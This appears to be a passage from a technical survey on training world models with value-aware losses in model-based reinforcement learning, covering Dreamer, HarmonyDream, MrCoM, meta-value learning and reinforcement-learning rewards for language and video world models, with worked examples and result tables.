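A value model can also mislead the world model because it is out of date. Modhe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, traced some of the failures of value-aware losses to this. Their method uses the model-advantage, which compares the value of the state that actually followed with the average value of the world model's predictions:

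$$A(s,s') = \gamma\Big(V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{\hat s' \sim p_\theta}\big[V(\hat s')\big]\Big)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a predicted probability of 0.5 that the bridge holds, the model-advantage is +0.45 when the bridge holds and −0.45 when it collapses. The average over real crossings is $0.4 \times 0.45 - 0.6 \times 0.45 = -0.09$, so the model overestimates the value of crossing. If the rewards are known, the discounted sum of these averages along real trajectories equals the total error in the policy's value.

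The equation holds only if $V$ is the policy's value inside the current world model. Each update to the world model changes that value, but standard algorithms make many such updates before they train the value model again. Modhe and colleagues therefore refit the value model on trajectories from the current world model after every 20 updates in SLBO, an algorithm that trains its policy on a world model's predictions, and after every 5 in MBPO. Refitting requires no new data from the environment. It also gives the value model some training on states that the world model predicts, so its outputs there are less arbitrary, though they are only as accurate as the world model.

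Summing over whole trajectories gives only one training signal per trajectory. To get one per transition, Modhe and colleagues minimise the absolute value of the model-advantage at each step. In the bridge example, leaving out the constant $\gamma$, the expected loss is $0.4 + 0.2\,q$, the same as for the squared loss with one sampled prediction, so the world model would again learn to predict a collapse every time. Squaring the errors would avoid this bias in the example if the average over the model's predictions were exact. The bias does not appear in deterministic simulators like those in their experiments.

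In SLBO, their value-aware loss did better than likelihood alone on most tasks, and refitting the value model helped on all but the two easiest. The loss performed about as well as the full SLBO algorithm, which adds a term for the change between consecutive states. In MBPO, a stronger baseline, value-aware losses came close to likelihood on five tasks but didn't beat it, and they did very badly on Ant and half-cheetah. Each result comes from five runs. As with VaGraM, whether the value-aware loss appears to help depends largely on the baseline.

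### Combining value with other predictions

Most practical systems train the world model to predict rewards or values together with a more informative target, either the next observation or the next latent state.

TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, developed for continuous control, uses latent states and never reconstructs an observation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified version of the losses in this family of methods. With a weight $w$ on each, they add up to

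$$w_r\,(\hat r - r)^2 + w_Q\,\big(\hat Q(z,a) - y\big)^2 + w_z\,\|\hat z' - \mathrm{sg}(z')\|^2$$

The first term compares the predicted and actual rewards. The second compares the predicted value of an action with a target $y$ built from later rewards. The third compares the predicted latent state $\hat z'$ with the encoding of the observation that followed. The stop-gradient symbol, sg, means that training treats this encoding as fixed. Without it, the encoder could reduce the third term by moving its targets towards the predictions. In the extreme case, it would map every observation to the same latent state, which is trivial to predict. The reward and value terms also help prevent this, because a single latent state cannot have two different values.

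The third term gives the model a detailed target at every step, including during long stretches without reward. But the model does not have to predict the colour of the planks if the encoder leaves it out, so irrelevant detail is easier to ignore than when the model has to reproduce the whole image.

Hansen and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier methods on 104 tasks, with the same settings throughout. They compare complete agents, so the results do not show how much of the improvement comes from the value term. Using the same settings for every task requires careful scaling, because a task with rewards in the thousands would otherwise produce far larger errors than one with rewards below 1. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), which uses a similar design, handles this by compressing rewards and values with a logarithm, dividing the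 range into bins and predicting the right bin.

### What trains Dreamer's world model

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn from images. It has a world model and a value model, but in its basic design the value model does not train the world model. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HarmonyDream*, write the world model's loss as

$$L = w_o L_o + w_r L_r + w_d L_d$$

$L_o$ is the error in reconstructing the image, $L_r$ is the error in predicting the reward, and $L_d$ is the KL divergence between the latent state predicted before seeing the image and the one inferred after. The policy and the value model learn only from sequences that the world model generates, as *MuDreamer* (2024) also describes. Value gradients pass back through the world model to reach the policy, but they update only the policy's parameters.

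But the third version, DreamerV3, adds a loss for the value model on replayed data, with a weight of 0.3 (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023). If the gradient of that loss also reaches the encoder, value errors help shape the latent state. Anyone using DreamerV3 as a baseline without value-based training should check where the code stops this gradient.

The reward term is closely related to a value term, since value is a discounted sum of rewards. The environment supplies the reward directly, so the target has none of a value model's errors. However, each reward describes only a single step. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching the far bank, the reward loss gives little information about the bridge until the robot gets there, whereas a good value model would distinguish a sound bridge from a weak one earlier.

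### Choosing the weights

Dreamer gives all three loss terms a weight of about 1 by default, but their influence is not equal. A 64 × 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, while the reward is a single number. On the robot-arm tasks that Ma and colleagues studied, the image loss was about a hundred times larger than the reward loss.

They found that DreamerV2 learned much faster on these tasks when they multiplied the reward weight by 10 or 100. In one task, the robot had to pull up a lever. With the standard weight, the world model predicted that the lever would rise with the arm even when the arm had missed it, so it predicted rewards that never came. Raising the weight to 100 corrected this. Removing the image loss made learning slower and less reliable. With the reward weight at 100, the error in predicting rewards on held-out data was 0.379 with the image loss and 0.416 without it,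 so learning to reconstruct images also helped the model predict rewards.

The best weight was 100 for the lever but 10 for a similar task with a handle. HarmonyDream avoids this search by learning a scale $\sigma_i$ for each term:

$$\sum_i \left[\frac{L_i}{\sigma_i} + \ln(1+\sigma_i)\right]$$

A larger $\sigma_i$ reduces a term's weight but increases a logarithmic penalty. If the penalty were $\ln \sigma_i$, the best $\sigma_i$ would equal the average loss, and every weighted loss would average 1. A reward loss of 0.001 would then get a weight of 1,000. In tests, such large weights sometimes made training diverge. Using $\ln(1 + \sigma_i)$ instead lowers that weight to about 31.

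For example, suppose the image loss is 100 and the reward loss is 1. With equal weights, the reward loss makes up about 1% of the total. HarmonyDream would scale the losses to about 0.99 and 0.62, which raises the reward loss's share to about 38%.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which an agent gets only 100,000 steps per game, or about two hours of play. Scores are percentages of human performance, with random play at zero.

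| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, published result | 112% | 49% |
| DreamerV3, rerun by Ma and colleagues | 108% | 42% |
| DreamerV3 with HarmonyDream | 136.5% | 67.1% |

HarmonyDream matched or beat the rerun in 23 of the 26 games. Gopher alone accounts for about half of the gain in the mean, so the mean overstates how broad the improvement was. The median, which is less sensitive to any single game, also rose substantially.

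On the standard DeepMind Control tasks, which use simulated robots against plain backgrounds, HarmonyDream made little difference except on one of the harder tasks, running with a four-legged robot. Gains were also marginal in Crafter, a survival game with simple graphics. HarmonyDream helped much more on a version of the Control tasks that randomises colours, lighting and backgrounds. This fits the results for VaGraM. Extra weight on what matters for the task helps when the images contain a lot of irrelevant detail, or when important objects take up few pixels.

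An earlier test on DreamerV2 suggested a weaker role for the reward. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) stopped one training signal at a time from shaping the latent states and measured performance on 55 games. Blocking the image gradients made performance worse in 51 games, while blocking the reward gradients made it worse in 22 and better in 15. The reward loss had its standard small weight, so the test does not show how useful a properly scaled reward signal would have been.

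### What a larger weight cannot fix

A world model trained only to predict value need not distinguish between states that have the same value. Changing the weight on the value loss does not fix this, because it adds no information to the target. Suppose a robot's chance of reaching the far bank depends on both the strength of the bridge and the charge in its battery. A value of 0.5 could mean a strong bridge and a weak battery, or the reverse, and the model can predict that value correctly without telling the two apart.

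Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested how training targets affect what a world model like DreamerV3's represents. The images combined four slowly changing, task-relevant numbers with a visually dominant distraction. Vakalis then measured how well a linear probe could recover the four numbers from the model's latent state. The probe explained 76.5% of their variation when the model was trained to predict all four, but only 10% when it was trained to predict a single value that depended on them. Training on one, two, three or four independent targets led the model to represent exactly that many independent combinations of the numbers. Increasing the weight on a single target did not make up for the missing ones.

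The targets in this experiment were linear combinations of the four numbers, and a more complicated value function might carry more information. Vakalis also found that a single reward was enough when the four numbers were clearly visible in each image, because reconstruction then captured them. The limitation therefore applies to information that the other training signals miss. Training on several different value targets can overcome this limitation, which is one argument for using values that span several tasks.

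In an exploratory test, Vakalis found a related problem in a model trained to predict the next token. The data were sufficient to identify a coefficient that governed part of each sequence, but the model never learned it because tracking it would have reduced the loss by only about 0.3%. Adding an output trained to predict the coefficient fixed this. A language world model could similarly fail to track a fact that strongly affects value but has little effect on the likelihood of the text.

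Another recent result favours combining signals. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), a paper on a robot-control system, found that training a world model to predict only value made it less accurate even at estimating value. It attributes this to leaving the model's ability to predict the future unused. The additional signal can be a latent representation instead of the image itself. Hauri and Zenke's *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) uses this approach in a version of Dreamer, and warns that reconstructing observations can make latent states sensitive to details that don't matter for the task.

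### When data are scarce

A value-aware loss should help most when data are scarce, because the world model cannot yet learn everything. But the value model also has little data at that stage. HarmonyDream's results on Atari 100k show that extra weight on observed rewards can help within two hours of play. VaGraM failed with 20 distracting dimensions because its value model had too little data to identify what matters.

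One response is to increase the weight on value as training proceeds. *Boosting World Models Learning via Latent-Space Value Alignment*, an ICML 2026 paper, adds a value-based term to the latent states of an existing world model and adjusts its weight automatically, so that the agent first learns the environment's basic dynamics and then gradually concentrates on details that affect decisions. The paper reports consistent improvements to existing methods on Atari 100k and DeepMind Control with almost no extra computation. A comparison with a well-chosen fixed weight would show how much of the improvement comes from changing the weight during training.

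## Values learned across tasks or across training

The value models described so far rate states for a single task. A meta-value model covers either several tasks at once or the later course of learning. The term can mean three things, and evidence about one has little bearing on the others.

- **The value of a state across several tasks.** Researchers have used this to train a world model.
- **The value of what a learner knows.** Researchers have used this to reward agents for exploring, but not to train a world model.
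- **The value of a point in training.** This rates a set of parameters by how well later versions of them will perform. Researchers have tested it only on small games.

### One value for several tasks

*MrCoM* (Xiong, Mu and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) trained one world model on data from several simulated robots. One model is unlikely to predict everything about every robot accurately, so the method uses a shared value model to direct it towards what affects value. The method has three steps, where $z$ is the latent state.

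1. For each task $i$, fit a value model $V_i$ with the Bellman equation.
2. Fit a shared value model $\bar V$ to all of them by minimising the average of $\big(V_i(z) - \bar V(z)\big)^2$ over tasks.
3. Penalise the world model when its predictions have a different shared value from the state that actually followed:

$$L_v = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\bar V(z') - \mathbb{E}_{\hat z' \sim p_\theta}\big[\bar V(\hat z')\big]\Big|$$

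The total loss is $L_{\text{var}} + 0.1\,L_s + L_v$. The first term trains the model to reconstruct observations and predict latent states, much as Dreamer does. The second discourages part of the latent state from storing details that the action and recent history don't determine.

$L_v$ is a value-aware loss that uses the shared value instead of a single task's value. Like the loss that Modhe and colleagues used, it takes the absolute difference, so on the bridge it would push $q$ towards 0. The robots' simulator is deterministic, so this bias should matter little in the experiments.

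### When averaging hides what matters

The shared value that minimises the loss in step 2 is the average of the tasks' values. Those values can conflict, as when a demolition crew wants the bridge to collapse and the robot wants it to hold.

| Task | Value if the bridge holds | Value if it collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Robot crossing the river | 1 | 0 |
| Demolition crew | 0 | 1 |
| Shared average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

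Both tasks depend only on whether the bridge holds, but the shared value is the same whether it holds or fails. A loss based on that value is zero for every predicted probability $q$, so it gives the world model no training signal about the bridge. Separate squared losses for the two tasks would each be $(q-0.4)^2$, which is lowest at the correct probability, $q=0.4$.

In general, let $d_i$ be the difference between the values of "holds" and "collapses" in task $i$. The average of the separate squared losses is $(q-0.4)^2$ times the mean of $d_i^2$, while the squared loss on the shared value is $(q-0.4)^2$ times the square of the mean of $d_i$. The second factor is smaller by the variance of $d_i$ across tasks, so a shared value leaves out the part of the signal that comes from disagreement between tasks. With three crossing tasks for every demolition task, the shared loss would be a quarter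 as strong as the separate losses.

A shared value model averages values across tasks only when different tasks share a latent state. If the latent state identifies the task, the model can return that task's value. MrCoM's latent state draws on recent observations and actions, which should make it easy to tell one robot from another. But some of its tasks differ only in target speed, and the history contains no rewards, so the model would have to infer the target from the robot's behavior. A state in which the robot is running fast could be good for one target and bad for another, and the shared value would then average the two.

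MrCoM's reconstruction loss limits the damage, because it still trains the model to predict details that don't affect the shared value. Penalising errors in each task's value separately would be a more direct fix. It would also fit Vakalis's finding that a world model represents more of the relevant facts when it has several independent targets, since an average over many tasks is only one target.

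### How MrCoM performed

Xiong and colleagues merged data from a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and the half-cheetah, varying the robots' body sizes and target speeds. They then adapted the world model to one robot at a time. During adaptation, a policy trained on both real and generated experience, and the world model kept learning from the new data. The scores therefore measure how well the system adapts, not how well the world model predicts an unfamiliar robot before adaptation.

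The table shows the mildest and hardest of four settings. In the mildest, body sizes varied by up to 5% and target speeds went up to 20% of the maximum, in both training and testing. In the hardest, these limits were 10% and 50% in training but 20% and 100% in testing. Scores are normalised returns over five runs, and DreamerV3 was the best competing method in every row.

| Setting | Robot | MrCoM | DreamerV3 |
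|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Hopper | 57.7 ± 14.2 | 52.3 ± 12.6 |
| Mild | Walker | 60.8 ± 7.4 | 56.7 ± 12.0 |
| Mild | Cheetah | 48.6 ± 12.7 | 53.7 ± 17.4 |
| Hard | Hopper | 48.1 ± 13.8 | 36.6 ± 25.2 |
| Hard | Walker | 47.5 ± 10.3 | 30.0 ± 11.9 |
| Hard | Cheetah | 44.7 ± 11.2 | 41.7 ± 21.3 |

Across all four settings, MrCoM had the highest mean in 10 of 12 comparisons, although Xiong and colleagues claim 11. When only the robots' bodies varied, it came first in 7 of 12. They claim 5 of 6, which is true of the tests within the training range, but MrCoM came first in only 2 of the 6 outside that range. When they added noise to the observations or hid parts of them, it came first in 7 of 12, although they report 8.

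Most of these wins are small compared with the variation between runs. Of the 17 wins reported with a spread, only the walker's 17.5-point lead in the hard setting is larger than the spread of both methods.

In a supplementary experiment that trained on one robot at a time, MrCoM and DreamerV3 performed similarly, averaging 51.5 and 50.6 over the 12 tests. With the three robots' data merged, MrCoM fell to 49.7 and DreamerV3 to about 43. MrCoM's main strength seems to be that its score drops less when one model has to serve several robots.

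The shared value is probably only part of the reason. Xiong and colleagues tested four versions, each with one component removed, including one without the value term, and report that the complete method did best throughout. They present these results in a chart and don't state in their discussion how much performance fell without the value term. They single out the recent history as the most important component in the multi-robot setting. They did not test a version with a separate value for each task, which would show whether sharing the value helps or hurts.

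Their theory doesn't settle the matter either. It bounds the error in a policy's predicted return using errors in the dynamics, the latent states and the policy. They argue that the shared value reduces the policy error, but $\bar V$ does not appear in the bound.

### The value of what a learner knows

A state can also be valuable because of what the agent has learned on the way to it. Lidayan and colleagues study this with Bayes-adaptive decision processes, which include the agent's history of observations, actions and rewards in its state. The agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each environment it might be in, and updates these probabilities as the history $h$ grows. A learning algorithm is a policy for this larger process because it chooses an action for each combination of physical state and history.

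They split the optimal value $V^*(s,h)$ into two parts:

$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}}$$

Here $h_0$ is the empty history. The value of opportunity is what the agent's physical position would be worth if it had learned nothing, and the value of information is what its experience adds to that value.

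Suppose the bridge either always holds, with prior probability 0.4, or always collapses. A robot at the river that knows only this will take the detour, so the value of opportunity is 0.5. If the robot has already seen an inspection report showing that the bridge is sound, it can cross for a value of 1, so the information is worth 0.5. If the report shows that the bridge is unsound, the robot still takes the detour, so the information is worth nothing. The report's expected value before the robot reads it is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$.

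A designer can reward an agent for gaining information by making the potential a function of the history:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\Phi(h_t) - \Phi(h_{t-1})$$

Lidayan and colleagues extend the potential-based shaping theorem to this case. They show that potential-based rewards are the only shaping rewards guaranteed not to change which learning algorithm is best on average over the prior. The result applies to meta-reinforcement learning, in which an outer training process searches for a good learning algorithm. It assumes that only the outer process receives the shaping reward, so the learner cannot use it as evidence about the environment.

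One experiment tested potential-based shaping on a game with two levers, one of which paid out 10% of the time and the other 90%. The learner had ten pulls and did not know which lever was which. The potential was the number of times the learner had pulled whichever lever paid out first, which encouraged it to stay with that lever. With this potential, training found a good strategy sooner and still converged on the best one. When the same count was added to the reward as a plain bonus, training settled on a learner that kept pulling the first lever that paid out, even when it was the 10% lever.

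### When an agent can't exploit the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the potential at the end of an episode depends on what the agent learned during that episode, so it can favour one policy over another. Grześ's rule of setting this potential to zero would remove the effect, but it would also cancel the reward for information that remains useful in the next episode.

Lidayan and colleagues instead require the potential to be bounded and never to fall during training. Such a potential must eventually stop rising by any noticeable amount. After that, it can't give any policy an advantage larger than a chosen margin $\varepsilon$, so the policy with the highest shaped return has a real return within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The guarantee doesn't cover how long this takes, and the reward can still mislead the agent before then. The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same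 length. If one ends early, the designer has to add its remaining shaping rewards at the last step.

The noisy television is a standard example of the problem these conditions prevent. A common way to encourage exploration is to reward the agent for its world model's prediction error, because large errors usually mean that something is new. A television that shows random images is never predictable, so the agent can keep collecting this reward forever by watching it.

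Lidayan and colleagues built a small version of the noisy-television problem with eight states in a row and a single real reward, worth 1, at the far end. Near the start, a "watch" action moved the agent at random between two neighbouring states. The world model predicted the next state correctly only half the time, however many times the transition was repeated. The bonus was $\eta/2$ times the prediction error, where $\eta$ sets the bonus's size, so watching gave an average bonus of $\eta/4$ per step. At $\eta = 4$, this equalled the reward for reaching the goal, and at this value and above the agent reliably learned to watch.

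Two potentials replaced the bonus. One depended on the physical state and was higher in unfamiliar places. The other was a smoothed record of the world model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions. Watching television cannot keep raising that accuracy, so the reward for watching it runs out. Over 20 runs, agents with the new reward explored better than agents with no extra reward and did not get stuck at the television.

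The potential here measures the world model's accuracy, but the reward trains the agent. The world model, a simple table of counts, benefits only because the agent collects more useful data. Potentials over information are therefore a promising way to choose the data a world model learns from. They don't change its prediction loss, so they avoid the direct bias of a value bonus.

### The value of a point in training

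An ordinary value function adds up rewards over future steps in the environment. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, add up performance over future steps of training. If $x_t$ is the set of parameters after $t$ updates and $f(x_t)$ is the expected return with those parameters, the meta-value is

$$V(x_t) = f(x_t) + \gamma f(x_{t+1}) + \gamma^2 f(x_{t+2}) + \dots$$

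Each update then follows the gradient of this sum instead of the gradient of present performance:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \nabla V(x_t)$$

The definition is circular because the meta-value depends on future updates, which themselves depend on the meta-value. Cooijmans and colleagues handle this by training a value model on sequences of updates, using a Bellman equation in which each update is one time step.

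Suppose one version of a world model always sends the robot on the detour, for a value of 0.5, and further training on those trips changes nothing. Another version sends it to a ferry, which the robot uses badly at first, for a value of 0.4, but the data from that trip raise the value to 0.8 from the next update onwards. The first version performs better at present, but with a discount of 0.9 per update, its meta-value is $0.5/0.1 = 5$, while the second version's is $0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.8/0.1 = 7.6$.

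Cooijmans and colleagues developed meta-value learning for games in which several players learn at once, because each player's update affects how the others learn. In one simple game with two stable outcomes, ordinary gradient learners ended up at whichever was closer, even when both players preferred the other one. With a discount factor above 0.9, meta-value learners reached the preferred outcome from every starting point tested. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a meta-value learner scored −0.55 against an ordinary gradient learner, which scored −2.00.

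Cooijmans and colleagues suggest that their method also applies to problems with a single objective, which would include training a world model, but they didn't test this. The main obstacle is size, because the value model takes the parameters being trained as its input, and each policy in the repeated games had only five. They name neural-network policies as the method's main unsolved problem, and a neural world model would raise the same difficulty. The meta-value also depends on the training procedure, so changing the learning rate changes what a given discount means.

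### Training a model on the performance it leads to

Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, also train the world model for later performance, but without a meta-value model. They assume that the agent plans fully with its current world model, and ask how a small change to that model would change the agent's real return.

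1. Given the world model's parameters $\theta$, compute the optimal Q-values $Q^*$ inside the model.
2. Turn these into a policy that gives better actions higher probability. A policy that always took the best action would usually not respond to a small change in $\theta$.
3. Estimate how the policy's real return $J$ changes with its action probabilities.
4. Multiply the derivatives along the chain:

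$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi}\cdot\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Q^*}\cdot\frac{\partial Q^*}{\partial \theta}$$

The last factor is the difficult one, because planning can take many iterations. But the result of planning satisfies a Bellman equation, $g(\theta, Q^*) = 0$, where $g$ is the difference between the Q-values and their updated values. The implicit function theorem then gives the derivative from the end result alone:

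$$\frac{\partial Q^*}{\partial \theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial Q}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}$$

This differs from a value bonus because $J$ is the return in the real environment. A value bonus raises $q$ because "holds" is a good outcome. Here, training lowers $q$ when the detour is worth 0.5, because crossing earns less than the detour.

This objective does not require the prediction to be true, however. Suppose the robot crosses with probability $1/(1+e^{(0.5-q)/0.1})$. At the correct $q = 0.4$, it still crosses on 27% of trips and earns 0.473 on average. Lowering $q$ to 0 almost eliminates crossings and raises the average to 0.499, so training moves $q$ away from its correct value. This effect nearly disappears if the policy is less random. With 0.01 in place of 0.1, the robot at $q = 0.4$ crosses less than once in 20,000 trips, so lowering $q$ further barely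 changes the average.

Nikishin and colleagues found the same freedom in an environment with two states and two actions. Their method learned a deterministic world model that differed substantially from the real environment but had the same optimal Q-values. When they restricted the parameters so that no model could match the environment, the method obtained more reward than maximum likelihood training. They report a similar advantage with neural networks. Some of these models had a lower likelihood than a random model but still produced useful targets for training the value function.

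They also prove a bound on the error in the optimal Q-values that grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, compared with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ for maximum likelihood. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the two bounds start from different errors. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a total error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities can change a Bellman update by up to 0.495. Dividing this by $1-\gamma$ gives a Q-value error bound of 49.5, the same as the simulation lemma gives. The method's advantage is that it directly reduces the error in the Bellman update and can ignore prediction errors that don't affect the update.

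Using several tasks can restore the pressure towards a true prediction. Suppose the detour is worth 0.5 on half the robot's trips and 0.3 on the other half, and the robot knows which before it chooses. If $q$ is too high, the robot crosses when the detour is better, and if $q$ is too low, it takes the detour when crossing is better. With the same slightly random policy, average performance is highest at exactly $q = 0.4$, because the robot compares $q$ with each detour's value separately and the two kinds of trip correct opposite errors.

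## Training language and video world models with learned rewards

Developers usually train language and video world models by maximum likelihood first, and some now add a second stage of reinforcement learning. The reward in this stage can be any score a program can compute from a finished prediction, so a value model could supply it. Most of the rewards below measure something other than value, usually how closely the prediction resembles the real next state.

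### Why add reinforcement learning?

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a text state rarely has a single correct successor. "The bridge gave way" and "the bridge collapsed" describe the same event, but likelihood training rewards only the wording in the log. Scoring the finished prediction instead can give credit to both wordings.

Wu and colleagues give three other reasons. During likelihood training, the model predicts each step from the real earlier steps, so it never trains on inputs that contain its own mistakes, which build up over a long forecast. Many video world models also predict discrete codes that a separate decoder turns into images, so ordinary gradients cannot be used to train the model on a measure of image quality. Finally, likelihood training can teach shortcuts. In a set of robot videos, about 20% of the codes in each frame matched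 the previous frame, and the likelihood-trained model learned to repeat frames, with a repetition rate of 48.6%.

The table orders the rewards in this section by how far they are from the literal prediction.

| Reward | What it measures | Compares with the recorded outcome? | Relation to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match score | Literal agreement with the next state | Yes | None |
| Embedding distance | Agreement in meaning | Yes | None |
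| Language-model judge | Whether the important information is present | Yes | Indirect, through the judge's view of what is important |
| Behaviour consistency | Change in how likely an agent finds its next action | Yes | Resembles a value-aware loss |
| Video preference | Whether a video follows commands and looks right | No | Rates quality, not value |
| Task completion | Whether the prediction shows the task succeeding | No | A value bonus |

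Only the last of these gives the world model a higher reward for predicting good outcomes. The behaviour-consistency reward weights errors by their effect on decisions, as a value-aware loss does, but it doesn't estimate how good a state is.

### Match scores

Wu and colleagues' first test used 76,369 transitions from 31 text games. The world model had to predict the new state of the game's objects, the reward and whether the task was complete. Each prediction scored 1 if all three parts were correct and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

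| World model | Action changed nothing | Action changed the state | All transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, supervised | 38.9 | 24.2 | 32.9 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 73.6 | 33.1 | 57.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, supervised | 65.9 | 31.3 | 51.8 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 83.1 | 40.3 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4 | 73.9 | 51.6 | 64.8 |

About 85% of the smaller model's improvement came from transitions where the action changed nothing. The larger model overtook GPT-4 overall but stayed 11 points behind on transitions where the action had an effect. A planner depends heavily on those transitions to choose between actions, so the overall score probably overstates how useful the model is.

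On web pages, the reward was an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted changes that were correct) with recall (the share of real changes that the model predicted). F1 rose from 49.9% to 65.1%. Precision improved by 24 points and recall by 8.5, so the model mainly learned to stop predicting changes that didn't happen.

For video, Wu and colleagues added the pixel error to LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, and used the negative of the sum as the reward. A few hundred training steps with this reward reduced LPIPS from 14.8 to 13.4 on seven-frame predictions and lowered the repetition rate to 9.9%. Another 150,000 steps of likelihood training instead reduced LPIPS only to 14.5. Resampling the original model's predictions until one had no repetition gave an LPIPS of 14.4, so the drop in repetition explains less than a third of the improvement in LPIPS.

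They also trained five versions, each on a different image metric, none of which measures value. Each version generally did best on the metric it was trained on, so the choice of metric matters.

Better matches helped with one practical task, estimating how often robot policies succeed at opening and closing drawers. After the video model was trained with reinforcement learning, the policies' success rates inside it were closer to their real ones. People had to judge whether each simulated attempt succeeded, because a vision-language model had judged unreliably in early trials.

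### How match rewards lose probabilities

A match reward averages $0.6 - 0.2\,q$ on the bridge, which is why it pushes $q$ towards 0. A KL penalty of weight $\beta$ towards a reference model with $q = 0.4$ limits the change. Leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the best prediction satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.4}{0.6}\, e^{-0.2/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, $q$ falls only to 0.35. With $\beta = 0.1$ it falls to 0.08, and with $\beta = 0.01$ to about one in a billion. A real run would stop well before $q$ got that low, but then the predicted probability would depend on when training stopped as well as on how often the bridge holds.

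In Wu and colleagues' video experiments, a single prediction from the model trained with reinforcement learning was better than the best of five from the original model. With 100 predictions each, however, the original model's best was better. This suggests that reinforcement learning concentrated the predictions on fewer outcomes, although the test doesn't measure whether either model's probabilities were correct.

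A developer could correct the reward by subtracting the fraction of the group's other predictions that agree with the one being scored. In a large group, "holds" then earns $0.4 - q$ on average and "collapses" earns $0.6 - (1-q) = q - 0.4$. These rewards are equal at $q = 0.4$, the correct probability. If $q$ is higher, "collapses" earns more, so training lowers $q$.

This correction works only if GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With two possible outcomes, each group has at most two different rewards, and dividing removes the effect of the size of the gap between them. The prediction that matches the outcome still has the higher reward, so the advantages would be the same as before the correction.

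### Comparing meanings instead of words

A text match can fail because of harmless differences in wording. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) compares meanings instead. Its method, RWML, uses a frozen embedding model $E$, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The reward for a predicted state $\hat s'$ is

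$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat s'), E(s')\big) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets how close the meanings must be. The reward uses neither a value estimate nor information about whether the agent completed its task.

RWML trains one language model as both world model and agent. The model first learns to predict the results of actions and then tries to complete tasks. The researchers tested it on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and on τ² Bench, where an agent uses software tools to help customers. On τ² Bench, they scored predicted tool responses by word overlap because a missing field barely changed the embedding. The table shows the average percentage of tasks the agent completed.

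| Reward for predictions | ALFWorld | τ² Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Correct format only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Language-model judge, 0 or 1 | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| Language-model judge, graded from 0 to 1 | 3.6 | 33.7 |

Training with the format-only reward used the same data and amount of computation as RWML but barely helped. The gains therefore come from learning to predict, not just from more practice with the environment's text.

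On ALFWorld, the embedding reward clearly outperformed both judge rewards, and training with the graded judge made the agent perform worse than it did with no training. The judge was a much larger language model that was given the real next state along with the prediction, so it did not need knowledge of the game.

One published example shows that a vague prediction could still get the full score of 1 from the judge. The agent was about to walk to a countertop, and the world model predicted that the next observation would describe the countertop's contents or mention anything special about it. The real observation listed an apple, bread, knives and other objects. The prediction named none of them and would have been true of any countertop.

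A single example cannot show how much of the drop to 3.6% came from such exploitation, and the ALFWorld agent was evidently easy to damage even without a bad judge. Ordinary supervised training on the same transitions left it at 2.8%. RWML itself fell to 2.9% when the researchers stopped removing most of the easy transitions from the data. They attributed that drop to the small starting model, since 43.2% of the actions it took while collecting data were invalid. With cleaner, scripted data, keeping the easy transitions lowered the score only from 26.5% to 22.0%.

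The pattern on τ² Bench is weaker. Both judges ended within two points of the untrained model, and the graded judge did better than the binary one. These differences are smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was roughly 3 to 4 points. RWML reached 34.7% with the embedding alone and no word-overlap score, so much of its lead there depended on matching the structure of the tool responses. The researchers think the stronger starting model on τ² Bench was less prone to exploiting a judge.

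To check whether the model was exploiting the embedding reward, two people rated predictions without knowing which model had produced them. They counted a prediction as correct only if it contained everything critical to the task. Accuracy in these ratings rose from 11% to 67% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% on τ² Bench. Measured by the embedding reward, it rose from 16.8% to 76.2% and from 18.9% to 73.8%. If the model had mainly learned to exploit the reward, the human ratings would not have risen nearly as much.

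The embedding can still miss what matters for a particular task. In one example from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, the agent needed a knife, and the trained model predicted that a countertop held a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The real countertop held two butter knives, which ALFWorld treats as a different object, and no ordinary knife. The prediction is plausible for a kitchen, but an agent relying on it would go to the wrong place. A value-aware loss would give the word "knife" more weight than the rest of the list.

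The researchers also warn that with a loose threshold, above about $\tau = 0.5$, the model tends to write generic descriptions like the one that fooled the judge. They used 0.2 on ALFWorld and 0.4 for customers' replies, which are harder to predict.

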